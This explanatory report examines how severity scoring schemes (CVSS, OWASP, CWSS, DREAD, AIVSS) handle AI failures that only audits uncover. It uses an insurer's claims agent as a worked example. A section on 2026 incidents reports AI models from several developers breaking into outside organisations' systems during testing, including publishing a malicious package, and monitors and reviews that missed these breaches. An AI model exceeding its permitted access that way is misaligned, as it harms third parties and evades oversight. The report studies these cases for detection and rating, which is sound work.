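# Rating the severity of AI failures that only an audit can find

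## Which AI failures does routine monitoring miss?

A severity rating ranks a failure, or a weakness that could lead to one, by the harm it can do. Software vendors, safety engineers and regulators use these ratings to decide what to repair first, whom to warn and whether a system may stay in service. People can only rate failures they know about. Ordinary software failures are often easy to notice because the program crashes, a page fails to load or an alert wakes an engineer. AI systems fail in those ways too, but they also give wrong answers that have the same form as right ones, and these failures can go on for months until somebody checks the system's past work. Practitioners disagree about how to rate them. Some think a failure deserves a higher rating if nobody notices it, while others think severity should measure only harm. Knowing which failures get past everyday checks, and for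 how long, makes the dispute easier to follow.

### The terms, and an example in numbers

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps without a person approving each one) to settle claims, and the agent sometimes refuses a claim that the policy covers. Each wrong refusal is a failure, meaning that the system does something other than what it is there to do. In this report, severity is how much harm a single failure does if it occurs, so the severity of a wrong refusal is what one claimant loses by it. Likelihood is how often the failure occurs, or how probable it is in a stated period. Risk combines severity and likelihood, so a common failure that does little harm can carry the same risk as a rare one that does a great deal.

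Routine monitoring means the automatic and everyday checks that run while the system is in use, such as error alerts, output filters and complaint counts. An audit is a deliberate, periodic examination of the system or a sample of its work by people or tools outside that routine. An audit-only failure gets past routine monitoring and is found only in an audit, if at all. Detectability is how easily the operator notices that a failure is happening, and the exposure window is the time from the start of a failure to its discovery. For the insurer, the window applies to the persistent fault that causes wrong refusals rather than to each refusal, so it runs from the first wrong refusal until someone notices the fault, with losses accumulating throughout.

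The insurer's figures are invented, for easy arithmetic:

- The agent settles 10,000 claims a month. The example leaves invalid claims out of the count, so the insurer ought to pay all of these.
- The agent wrongly refuses 1 valid claim in 1,000.
- A wrong refusal costs the claimant $2,000 on average.
- No monitor flags the wrong refusals.
- Every three months, reviewers recheck the first 600 claims that the agent handles once the audit begins.
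- A reviewer who rechecks a wrong refusal recognises it as wrong 80% of the time.

Starting on the day they arrive, the reviewers check new claims, not a sample from the three months before the audit. The audit's 80% sensitivity is the chance that reviewers recognise a wrong refusal when they check it, not the chance that the whole audit finds at least one.

### Why a wrong refusal looks normal

On the insurer's dashboard, a wrong refusal looks like any other finished work. The agent replied to the claim within its time limit, with a correctly formatted letter that gave a reason and a clause number. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that standard monitoring of production software relies on error rates, response times and availability. These all measure whether a response arrived, so a prompt but wrong response passes every check.

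Checking whether the agent's decisions are correct requires an independent source of correct answers, and an insurer with a cheap, automatic one would hardly need the agent. Complaints are a weak substitute because people whose claims were rightly refused also complain, and under the example's assumptions, the extra complaints from people wrongly refused do not stand out.

Even an operator who scores the answers can miss failures if the scores are averaged. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, warn that a system with 87% mean accuracy may do well on routine tasks but fail unpredictably on complex ones, where the serious errors occur, because frequent easy cases dominate the mean. They also tested their own monitors on an early-stage agent that processed 120 bundles of synthetic accounting documents in 220 runs. The monitors could not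 tell runs with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the parts of the system fitted together hid the effects of the planted errors. The authors knew about those defects beforehand, so the result may not carry over to a mature system. It does show that adding monitors does not guarantee catching errors in individual tasks.

### Blind by neglect or blind by nature

Bajaj, an independent researcher, calls the general condition evaluation blindness and defines it formally. The definition uses a measurement M, which might be one error rate or a whole set of monitors, whose values follow some reference distribution while the system works properly. A state s in which the system has failed exhibits evaluation blindness with respect to M if the values of M remain indistinguishable from the reference distribution, up to a tolerance ε, and no auxiliary signal reveals the failure.

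The definition depends on what the operator measures, and Bajaj uses this to distinguish two kinds of blindness. She sets δ to 1 if at least one measurement in a given set leaves its normal range, and to 0 otherwise. Blindness is *incidental* when δ is 0 for the monitors in place but would be 1 for the full set of monitors that the system's observable signals could support, as when nobody switched on a filter for personal data. Blindness is *structural* when δ is 0 even for the full set, so that no function of the available signals separates the failing state from a healthy one.

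The insurer could face either kind. If the claim file and the policy wording together show that the refusal was wrong, a second program could in principle catch the error by rereading both, and the blindness is incidental. If the claim turns on a fact that never entered the insurer's records, such as an unlogged repair the claimant paid for in cash, the blindness is structural. An incidental failure stops being audit-only once the operator installs the missing monitor. A structural one needs a new kind of measurement. An audit confined to the same records would miss it too, so a reviewer would have to telephone the claimant.

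The line between structural and incidental blindness is less clear in practice than on paper. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning. Under one setting, the code applied an average over a whole sequence where it should have applied a separate ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word). The training loss fell as usual and the rewards rose, even though the calculation that steers the training was wrong. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also says an audit of the per-token ratios could detect the bug, and a training run has the quantities needed to compute them. By her own definition, the blindness therefore looks incidental, and she seems to count a measurement as "available" only if somebody has thought of making it.

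She regards most of the deployment failures in three of her six classes (model drift, integration and evaluation) as incidental. If she is right, many failures can be found only by an audit because of how the operator chose to monitor the system, and a rating that treats a failure as more severe because it is hard to detect is partly a rating of the operator.

### What the incident record supports

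Bajaj notes that an evaluation-blind failure has an infinite time to detection if the monitors stay the same. In practice, it is discovered when someone adds a monitor, when the harm becomes visible in another way, or when a person reviews the outputs directly. To see how often this happens, she collected 50 incidents. Fourteen are synthetic composites, which she leaves out of her frequency claims. The other 36 come from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems, academic papers and the press. She classed 19 of the 36, or 53%, as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and that an audit, a manual review or a user complaint revealed the incident. The table gives her figures by class, with the number of silent incidents calculated from her percentages.

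| Class of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (servers, memory, outages) | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration (prompts, retrieval and tools around the model) | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance (leaked data, invented citations) | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Model drift (behaviour shifts without the operator's doing) | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
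| Evaluation (the measuring apparatus itself fails) | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |
| All | 36 | 19 | 72 hours |

Her sixth class, operational failures, has no public incidents. The other classes fall in the expected order: a server that runs out of memory produces errors within seconds, while the results of a broken evaluation look reassuring for a month.

At most 19 of the failures in Bajaj's sample (53%) are audit-only, because her silent class includes failures found through user complaints, and an operator that counts complaints is doing a kind of routine monitoring. The 19 also include all 5 failures in the evaluation class, which are silent by her definition. Without that class, the count is 14 out of 31, or 45%.

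The labels also conflict with the detection times. At one point Bajaj defines silent failures as those that people discover weeks to months later. But more than half of the 36 incidents carry the label, so if every silent failure took weeks to find, the median time to detection for all 36 would also be weeks, and it is three days. The label makes sense only as a description of how an incident was discovered, regardless of how long that took.

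Bajaj labelled everything alone. A second rater independently assigned 20 incidents to classes and agreed with her on all 20, which is some evidence that the classes are clear, but this rater did not check the silent label, on which the headline figure depends. Bajaj acknowledges that the sample favours severe cases, since minor failures rarely reach a court or a regulator, and 81% of the public incidents rank as critical or high. One source is the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software in operation from 1999 that few would call AI. Four works that Bajaj cites as dating from 2025 have preprint identifiers from June and July 2026, and three of them are her main examples of earlier research on silent failures in deployment. This does not affect her incident data, but a reader should look the works up before relying on her account of them.

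A final limitation, which no labelling could fix, is that the collection includes only incidents someone has discovered. Failures still running undetected are missing, and the detection times come only from failures that people found. The collection is good evidence that serious AI failures that raise no alarm are common among those that become public, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they occur in AI systems in general.

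### Which metrics catch which failures

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven kinds of failure from production systems and judges whether standard metrics would catch each one within one evaluation cycle. The metrics are ROUGE and BERTScore, which score a text by its similarity to a reference text; accuracy and the related statistic AUC; and two laboratory benchmarks, AgentBench and MT-Bench. They miss four of the seven failures entirely and catch the other three only partly or late.

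| Failure | Standard measures with partial or late detection | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| An early error carries through later steps | Accuracy/AUC, AgentBench | Odd spikes in later decisions, after several days |
| A tool returns stale or incomplete data | None | Comparing tool delays with shifts in decisions |
| Outputs narrow to a few patterns | None | A deliberate audit of diversity, after one to two weeks |
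| The same request gets different answers by channel | MT-Bench | Paired test requests and replay audits |
| Right decision, wrong explanation | None | Altering the supposedly decisive factor, with almost no effect |
| The system falls back to a simpler method under load | Accuracy/AUC | Comparing delays with measures of quality |
| The system improves a proxy while the real goal suffers | None | Falling user retention and internal reviews, after several weeks |

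The second row comes closest to the insurer's problem. A service that supplied user profiles began to time out occasionally. Instead of reporting an error, the pipeline filled the gaps with cached or default values in the correct format, and the next stage treated them as valid when it applied its eligibility rules. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the system logs showed no failures. The first row describes a similar failure. A pipeline matched a client to a near-duplicate record, and each later step passed its own validation because it was correct for the wrong client. A reviewer looking at any single step would have found nothing wrong, so an audit that checks steps one at a time could miss this failure too.

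In most of these cases, signals that could have revealed the failure existed. In some, different teams had different signals, with engineers watching accuracy and product managers watching retention. This is what Bajaj calls incidental blindness.

Pandey's verdicts on the metrics deserve less weight than the descriptions. AgentBench and MT-Bench test models before deployment, so they can't be expected to detect problems that arise later, such as a stale cache. The monitoring framework that detects all seven failures in the paper is Pandey's own. The experiments run on simulated data, and in the best known of them Pandey narrowed the outputs from 20 categories to 3 while holding accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88 by design. Bajaj cites the flat accuracy as empirical data in support of her definition, although it is a premise of the simulation. The two papers are also not independent because Pandey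 was the second rater of Bajaj's incidents, which Bajaj discloses.

### Three late discoveries in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three AI developers learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computers weeks or months earlier, during training or testing. The dates of these incidents are better documented than most.

OpenAI's case has the fullest timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so the exposure window lasted up to 54 days. The team found the breach through a review, not an alarm. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes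 to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing old training and evaluation runs because of a separate incident in which its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, whose staff found the message a day later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. The government's own systems had not detected it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

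In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Anews reports that on 29 September the company said the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records. Anyone who rated the severity from the email alone would probably have rated it too low.

The second discovery came after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. In response, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its past cybersecurity test runs. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports that Anthropic halted the tests on 23 July, identified three breaches the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July. It went public on 30 July. The earliest breaches dated from April, so the longest exposure window was roughly three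 months. The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, a security firm. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In a statement published in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Anthropic says that neither company knew of the open connection until additional monitoring revealed it that July.

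*Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary) reports that the victims had not noticed the intrusions and that Anthropic conceded it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts. The evidence was therefore in Anthropic's own records. The operator who has to rate a failure can also miss it when it is plain to another party. In one of the breaches, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it, but the removal evidently did not alert anyone at Anthropic.

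The review did not find everything. Anthropic later explained that it had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, for speed, and that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth breach in them, from January. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, including a few weeks after the review's large and deliberate search.

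In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies, again during a test run by Irregular and through an internet connection that should not have been there. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular notified the affected AI developers in late July, about two months later. It doesn't report how Irregular found the breaches, so the discovery could have come from an audit, an alert or the news from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had seen no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, with Gemini stopping in each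 case before it did further damage. If that account is right, it is a fair point about severity, but it doesn't explain the two months before Irregular's notice.

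## Which modifiers do vulnerability scores use, and do any measure detection?

Security specialists have rated software weaknesses on a common scale for about twenty years, so their scoring schemes are a natural place to look for a rule about unnoticed attacks. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), from FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams. CVSS scores each vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 are medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical.

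CVSS cannot rate the insurer's wrong refusals as they stand, because no attacker causes them. Suppose the insurer's website also has a security flaw that lets any logged-in customer edit the notes on other people's claims. The agent reads those notes, so a malicious customer can use them to make it refuse valid claims.

### What goes into a CVSS score

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sets out four groups of metrics.

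| Group | Who fills it in | What it covers | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Usually the vendor | How easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and what a successful attack does | Sets the starting score |
| Threat | The user of the software | Exploit Maturity: whether attacks or attack code are known | Leaves or lowers it |
| Environmental | The user of the software | How much the affected system matters, and local conditions that change a base metric | Raises or lowers it |
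| Supplemental | Usually the vendor | Safety, Automatable, Recovery, Value Density, Vulnerability Response Effort, Provider Urgency | None |

The base group combines exploitability and impact metrics. The exploitability metrics record, for example, whether an attacker can work over a network and whether they need an account. The impact metrics record the loss of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data can no longer be trusted) and availability (the service stops). FIRST uses "severity" more broadly than this report does, to mean the combined result. This report still uses it to mean the harm from a single event, and calls the CVSS number a score.

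The score has no unit. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets, and ranked them with the Elo method used in chess. Five members of a working group of more than thirty then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the group averaged their choices. Experts therefore tended to rank flaws scoring 8 above those scoring 4, but the scores do not mean that the first group does twice the harm.

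### The metrics that come close to detection

No metric in the four groups measures whether the operator would notice an attack. A few come close.

Recovery, one of the supplemental metrics, records whether a system restores its services automatically, needs a person to restore them or cannot restore them at all. It doesn't cover the time before anyone notices the problem. The environmental metrics can account for local defences, but only by changing the value of an existing base metric. In one of FIRST's examples, an analyst who knows that a firewall cuts a database off from the internet changes the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent", which lowers the score from 5.1 to 4.9. The environmental metrics can't account for an alarm that reports an attack without hindering it, because no base metric covers detection.

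The integrity metric comes closest to measuring detection. FIRST counts a user's ability to deny having taken a critical action as a loss of integrity, for instance when the system keeps too few logs. The user guide describes an administrator who gives an attacker secret access to a system. When the incident is discovered, nobody can tell which administrator was responsible. The rule covers missing records because they prevent anyone from assigning blame after the discovery, but it does not raise the score when the discovery comes late.

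CVSS also makes some allowance for harm that builds up, but only for availability. If each attack leaks a little memory and repeated attacks bring the service down, the analyst may rate the availability impact as high. The integrity metric has no similar rule for many small changes to data, which is how the insurer's losses would accumulate.

### Exploit Maturity and the attack nobody reports

Exploit Maturity has three substantive values. *Attacked* applies if someone has reported an actual or attempted attack, or if tools exist that make the attack easier. *Proof-of-Concept* applies if demonstration code is public but no attacks or such tools are known. *Unreported* applies if none of these is known. It gives the lowest score because public attack code lets unskilled people join in, so a flaw without any is less likely to be attacked soon.

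An undetected attack, however, produces no reports. If a malicious customer edits claim notes and nobody notices, the insurer can truthfully select *Unreported*, which lowers the score. Exploit Maturity is the only part of CVSS that detection can affect, and poor detection reduces it.

FIRST provides a partial safeguard with a fourth value, *Not Defined*, for cases where the analyst lacks reliable information about threats. The calculation then treats the flaw as if attackers were already using it. This safeguard works only if the analyst separates "we have looked and found no attacks" from "we would not know". Reports from thousands of customers make the first statement plausible for a widely sold product. But if an insurer built a claims agent for its own use, its own monitoring may be the only source, and under the example's assumptions that monitoring does not flag wrong refusals.

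### Report Confidence, and why it disappeared

Version 3.1 of CVSS, which many organisations still use, calculates the temporal score by multiplying the base score by the values for Exploit Code Maturity, Remediation Level and Report Confidence, then rounding up to one decimal place. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives this formula in *CVSS v3.1 Equations*.

| Modifier in version 3.1 | Multipliers |
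|---|---|
| Exploit Code Maturity | High 1.00, Functional 0.97, Proof-of-Concept 0.94, Unproven 0.91 |
| Remediation Level | Unavailable 1.00, Workaround 0.97, Temporary Fix 0.96, Official Fix 0.95 |
| Report Confidence | Confirmed 1.00, Reasonable 0.96, Unknown 0.92 |

A modifier left undefined counts as 1.00, so none of them can raise a score. Together they can lower it by about a fifth.

*Report Confidence*, from CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's vulnerability coordination centre, defines the metric as the degree of confidence that the vulnerability exists and that its known technical details are credible. A rating of *Confirmed* requires, for example, detailed reports, a working reproduction or acknowledgement by the vendor.

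Report Confidence doesn't measure detection either, but it would often have lowered the scores of failures that only an audit can find. The first evidence of such a failure may be a few odd cases in a sample, and a language model may not repeat the error when a tester tries to reproduce it. A rater applying version 3.1 strictly would have lowered the score by 4% or 8% because the evidence was weak. This adjustment mixes up severity with the rater's confidence that the failure exists. A serious but poorly confirmed failure needs more investigation, and a lower score makes that less likely.

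FIRST retired Report Confidence and Remediation Level in version 4.0. The user guide's explanation for retiring Report Confidence is a brief note, "usually C", for *Confirmed*. *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* (2023), a blog post by the software security company Finite State about the preview of version 4.0, says that each metric almost always had the same value, but cites no data. If that is true, retiring them makes sense, because a metric that hardly varies cannot help anyone set priorities. But this reasoning is based on ordinary software flaws, which vendors have often confirmed before anyone publishes a score. It may not apply to AI failures that auditors infer from a few cases, and version 4.0 gives analysts nowhere to record how uncertain those inferences are.

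### Hard to find and hard to notice

Three other schemes do include discoverability or detectability. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find a weakness, and detectability is how easily the operator can notice an attack. Low discoverability is a reason for a lower rating, because attackers are less likely to use a weakness they struggle to find. If the operator struggles to notice an attack, it can go on for longer, so low detectability is, if anything, a reason for a higher rating. People call both conditions "hidden", but they need separate names because a rater who treats them as one factor can move the rating the wrong way.

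DREAD, a scheme from Microsoft, rates discoverability but not detection. Its name stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In the early version, analysts rated each factor from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings; a later version used 1 to 3 and added them up. Some practitioners always give discoverability the top rating because they assume someone will eventually find the flaw, so the factor no longer affects how flaws rank against each other.

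The Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS), published by the non-profit MITRE, produces a score from 0 to 100 and has three relevant factors:

- **Likelihood of Discovery** has the weights 1.0 for high, 0.6 for medium and 0.2 for low. It concerns discovery by an attacker.
- **Finding Confidence** has the weights 1.0 for a weakness proven true, 0.8 for one proven only locally (the faulty code exists, but nobody has shown that an attacker can reach it) and 0 for one proven false. It resembles the old Report Confidence.
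- **Internal Control Effectiveness** runs from 1.0 where the software has no protection against the weakness to 0 where the protection is complete.

The last of these rates how far a control stops attackers from exploiting the weakness, rather than whether it detects them. An alarm is a kind of control, but one that only tells the operator about a completed attack would earn little or no credit.

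The Risk Rating Methodology of OWASP, a non-profit for software security, has both concepts as separate factors. Analysts rate eight likelihood factors on a scale from 0 to 9 and average them. An average below 3 is low, one from 3 to below 6 is medium and anything higher is high. They rate impact in the same way, and a table combines the two levels into an overall risk. The two factors that matter here have these values:

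| Ease of discovery (by attackers) | | Intrusion detection (by the operator) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically impossible | 1 | Active detection in the application | 1 |
| Difficult | 3 | Logged and reviewed | 3 |
| Easy | 7 | Logged without review | 8 |
| Automated tools available | 9 | Not logged | 9 |

The two scales fit the distinction, because a flaw that attackers cannot find scores low and an attack that the operator cannot see scores high. OWASP gives "logged and reviewed" a 3 and "logged without review" an 8, so it treats a log that nobody reads as almost worthless. Anthropic had the logs and transcripts of its breached test runs for months before it searched them, which would put those runs at 8. However, the scale does not distinguish a daily review from a quarterly one, so an operator that relies on a periodic audit could claim a 3.

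### The insurer's flaw under CVSS and OWASP

The flaw in the claim notes scores 6.5 in CVSS 3.1, which is a medium rating. An attacker can exploit it over the network without special conditions or another user's help, but needs an ordinary customer account. The attack reveals no data and stops no service, but its integrity impact is high because it changes data the agent uses to make decisions.

For OWASP, suppose the other six likelihood factors add up to 26: the attacker needs some technical skill (3), has little to gain (1), needs some access (7) and is a logged-in user (6), while the flaw is easy to exploit (5) but not widely known (4). The two remaining factors depend on the situation.

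| Situation | CVSS 3.1 base score | OWASP likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to find, edits logged and reviewed | 6.5 | (26 + 7 + 3) / 8 = 4.5 |
| Difficult to find, edits logged and reviewed | 6.5 | (26 + 3 + 3) / 8 = 4.0 |
| Easy to find, edits not logged | 6.5 | (26 + 7 + 9) / 8 = 5.25 |
| Difficult to find, edits not logged | 6.5 | (26 + 3 + 9) / 8 = 4.75 |

In OWASP, making the flaw harder to find lowers the likelihood score by half a point, and removing the log raises it by three quarters of a point. Neither change affects the CVSS base score. Ease of discovery has no effect because FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability". Removing the log has no effect because the integrity impact is already at its maximum.

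The CVSS score does change once the insurer adds the temporal modifiers. If nobody has reported an attack and no attack code exists, a multiplier of 0.91 lowers it from 6.5 to 6.0. Without a log, the insurer is less likely to have an attack to report, so the missing log makes this reduction more likely, even though it raises the OWASP rating.

Detection has little effect on the OWASP score, though. Intrusion detection is one of eight likelihood factors, so even a move from 1 to 9 raises the average by only one point, and all four situations stay in the medium band. Counting detection under likelihood is also only partly right. Good detection can deter attackers or stop an attack early, but it also limits how much harm accumulates. Suppose a malicious customer causes 10 wrong refusals a month, as many as the agent already produces by itself. At $2,000 each, claimants lose $20,000 if the insurer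 notices after one month and $60,000 after three. The harm per refusal is the same in both cases, and neither scheme has a factor for how many months pass before the insurer notices.

### How much one reading of a metric matters

These differences are small compared with the disagreements between people applying the same scheme. If an analyst decided that the insurer's attacker needs no account, perhaps because anyone can open one in a minute, the score would rise from 6.5 to 7.5, and the flaw's rating would change from medium to high. If the analyst instead rated the integrity impact as low, the score would fall to 4.3.

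NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc. as of 09/05/2025* (2025) records one such disagreement about a flaw. The vendor thought an attacker needed low privileges, while NVD's analyst thought none were needed. That difference alone changes the score by about half a point under the version 3.1 formula.

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) describe a real vulnerability report in which reading one metric differently moves the score by up to 1.4 points and can change its severity level. This is only one case, but the change is larger than any Report Confidence can make, since that modifier lowers a score by at most 8%, or 0.8 points on a score of 10. In a case study of four reports, they also found that two published sets of ratings disagreed on three.

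In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues tested eight language models on 240 reports for which the vendor and the researcher who found the flaw had agreed on a full set of CVSS metrics. With prompting alone, the best setup chose the correct level for just under half of the reports, and every setup overrated at least 45% of them. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind current ones, so the accuracy figures may no longer hold. Their explanation, which is less tied to these models, is that one plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, but a low score requires that no worse route exists, which a report rarely establishes. A human rater has the same problem with a failure that leaves few traces.

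### Is detection the user's business?

FIRST responds to complaints that CVSS leaves things out by saying that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The specification excludes the number of affected customers and the money lost from CVSS, and leaves organisations to weigh them in their own procedures.

This is a good defence for the base score. A vendor publishes one score for all its customers and cannot know which of them read their logs. If detection counted, the same flaw would need a different base score at every company, and the score would no longer describe the flaw. The defence is weaker where the product determines what anyone can see. Software that keeps no record of edits lacks that record at every customer's site, so this property is as constant as any that the base group covers. FIRST already accepts this in its rule on deniable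 actions, but only for establishing who is to blame.

The defence works less well for the full score, which includes threat and environmental metrics and which FIRST describes as "much closer to 'Risk'". Users are supposed to describe their own circumstances through these metrics, and those circumstances plainly include monitoring. Yet an insurer that knows it would miss an attack cannot raise the score for that reason. Rating integrity as especially important would not raise it either, because the calculation already assumes the highest importance unless the user selects a lower one. FIRST also left detection out of the supplemental metrics, which do not affect the score.

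Leaving users to assess risk also assumes that they will do so. Public databases typically supply only base scores, and an organisation that ranks its repairs by those scores makes no allowance for detection.

FIRST's extensions framework lets an industry add a new group of metrics to CVSS. These metrics may change the score, provided that the official metrics and formulas stay the same and the result stays between 0 and 10. An industry could add a detection metric this way without FIRST's approval, since FIRST only advises on extensions. The metric's designers would have to decide how much to raise a score when a monitor cannot detect the failure, because the expert rankings behind version 4.0 did not cover this.

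## How do scores built for AI treat failures that are hard to see?

OWASP publishes a score for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), in addition to its older Risk Rating Methodology. It starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and Spektion, a security company, still described it as the current version in mid-2026.

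AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw does more harm in an agent than in ordinary software. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that exposes a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent could read the database, interpret it and email the results to a competitor without anyone's approval.

### How AIVSS arrives at a score

A rater works through four steps:

1. Score the flaw under CVSS 4.0. OWASP rules out scores from version 3.1, because the two versions have different metrics.
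2. Rate the agent on ten factors, each at 0, 0.5 or 1, and add them up.
3. Calculate the uplift: (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier.
4. Calculate the score: (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor, rounded to one decimal place.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP uses the CVSS bands and calls them severity levels, but in this section severity means the harm from a single event.

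In one of OWASP's examples of memory poisoning, a disgruntled employee with high privileges tampers with the database that a company's public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal information. The table gives OWASP's ratings for that agent. The last column gives ratings for the insurer's claims agent, assuming it works alone, keeps no memory between claims and records a reason for each refusal.

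| Factor | What it covers | Memory poisoning | Insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | Breadth and power of the tools it can use | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | Control through ordinary language | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Use of wider surroundings in decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-Determinism | Different results from the same input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Lack of logs and traceable reasoning | 1 | 0.5 |
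| Persistence | Memory between sessions | 1 | 0 |
| Identity | Switching roles or permissions | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-Agent | Dependence on other agents | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-Modification | Changing its own instructions, tools or code | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | 7.5 | 4.0 |

The memory-poisoning flaw has a CVSS base score of 5.8. With the default multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06. In its example, OWASP gives no credit for safeguards, so the total is 8.86, which rounds to 8.9 and rates as high, just short of critical.

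### A missing exploit outweighs an opaque agent

Two of these inputs, opacity and the threat multiplier, depend on what people can see. Opacity concerns how visible the agent's workings are, and the threat multiplier depends on whether anyone has reported an exploit. The next table shows three of OWASP's examples with one input changed at a time. The second and third examples are close to audit-only failures. In one, a programming error leaves gaps in the logs of several agents. In the other, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal, and the assistant gives inaccurate answers without setting off any monitor.

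| Example | OWASP's score | Opacity at 0 | No known exploit | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 8.9 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Missing logs | 8.3 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Goal drift | 7.1 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Before rounding, Opacity adds about 0.4 points to the memory-poisoning score, while the lack of a known exploit removes about 1.5. Opacity adds less because it is one of ten factors, and the formula's multiplier roughly halves the contribution of all ten. The reduction for having no known exploit is larger than Opacity's contribution for any agent whose factors add up to more than about 2. In OWASP's examples, they add up to between 6.5 and 9.5.

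OWASP tells raters to treat scores in the same band as equivalent. Memory poisoning stays in the high band under either change, so by that rule neither matters for it. But the ratings for missing logs and goal drift both fall from high to medium if nobody knows of an exploit.

The missing logs show the problem most clearly, because the flaw itself helps to lower the score. As with the insurer's unlogged edits under CVSS, missing logs make it less likely that anyone will find evidence of an attack. Without that evidence, a rater can select "unreported", which lowers the score from 8.3 to 6.8.

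OWASP could answer that the multiplier reflects how ready an attack is, not whether the operator would notice it, and that an attack nobody has worked out is a smaller threat than one with published instructions. This is a fair answer for a flaw that exists only in theory, but it is less convincing for one that someone may already be exploiting, because here, as in CVSS, "no known exploit" may only mean that nobody has noticed an attack.

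OWASP justifies its high default by arguing that attackers increasingly use AI systems to turn demonstrations, or even descriptions of a vulnerability, into working attacks. That argument also counts against such a large discount. If a description is enough, it is hard to see why a flaw without attack code should get half the uplift. However, the discount applies only if a rater chooses it, since a rater with no information about exploits should use the default of 0.97.

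### Failures with no attacker

AIVSS starts from CVSS, so it is also hard to apply to the insurer's wrong refusals, which no attacker causes. OWASP's missing-logs example poses the same difficulty, because its cause is a programming error. OWASP scores it by treating an ordinary user, who can trigger the unlogged actions, as the attacker, and by counting the gaps in the logs as a low integrity impact. This gives a base score of 5.3.

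The insurer could use this solution by treating the claimant as the user who triggers the failure. If the claimant loses $2,000, a base of 5.3 and a factor sum of 4.0 give an uplift of 4.7 × 0.40 × 0.97 = 1.82 and a score of 7.1, which is high. A stricter rater could object that there is no known exploit, since there is nothing to exploit, and the same loss would score 6.2, or medium. A third rater might decide that there is no vulnerability under CVSS and enter a base of 0, which would lower the score for that loss to 3.9, or low.

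Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems avoids formulas but also presupposes an attacker. The company's security response team uses it as a guide when outsiders report flaws. The rating depends on the kind of flaw:

- For attacks that manipulate a model's answers, it depends on what the attacker gains.
- For attacks that corrupt a model in training, it depends on what people use the model for.
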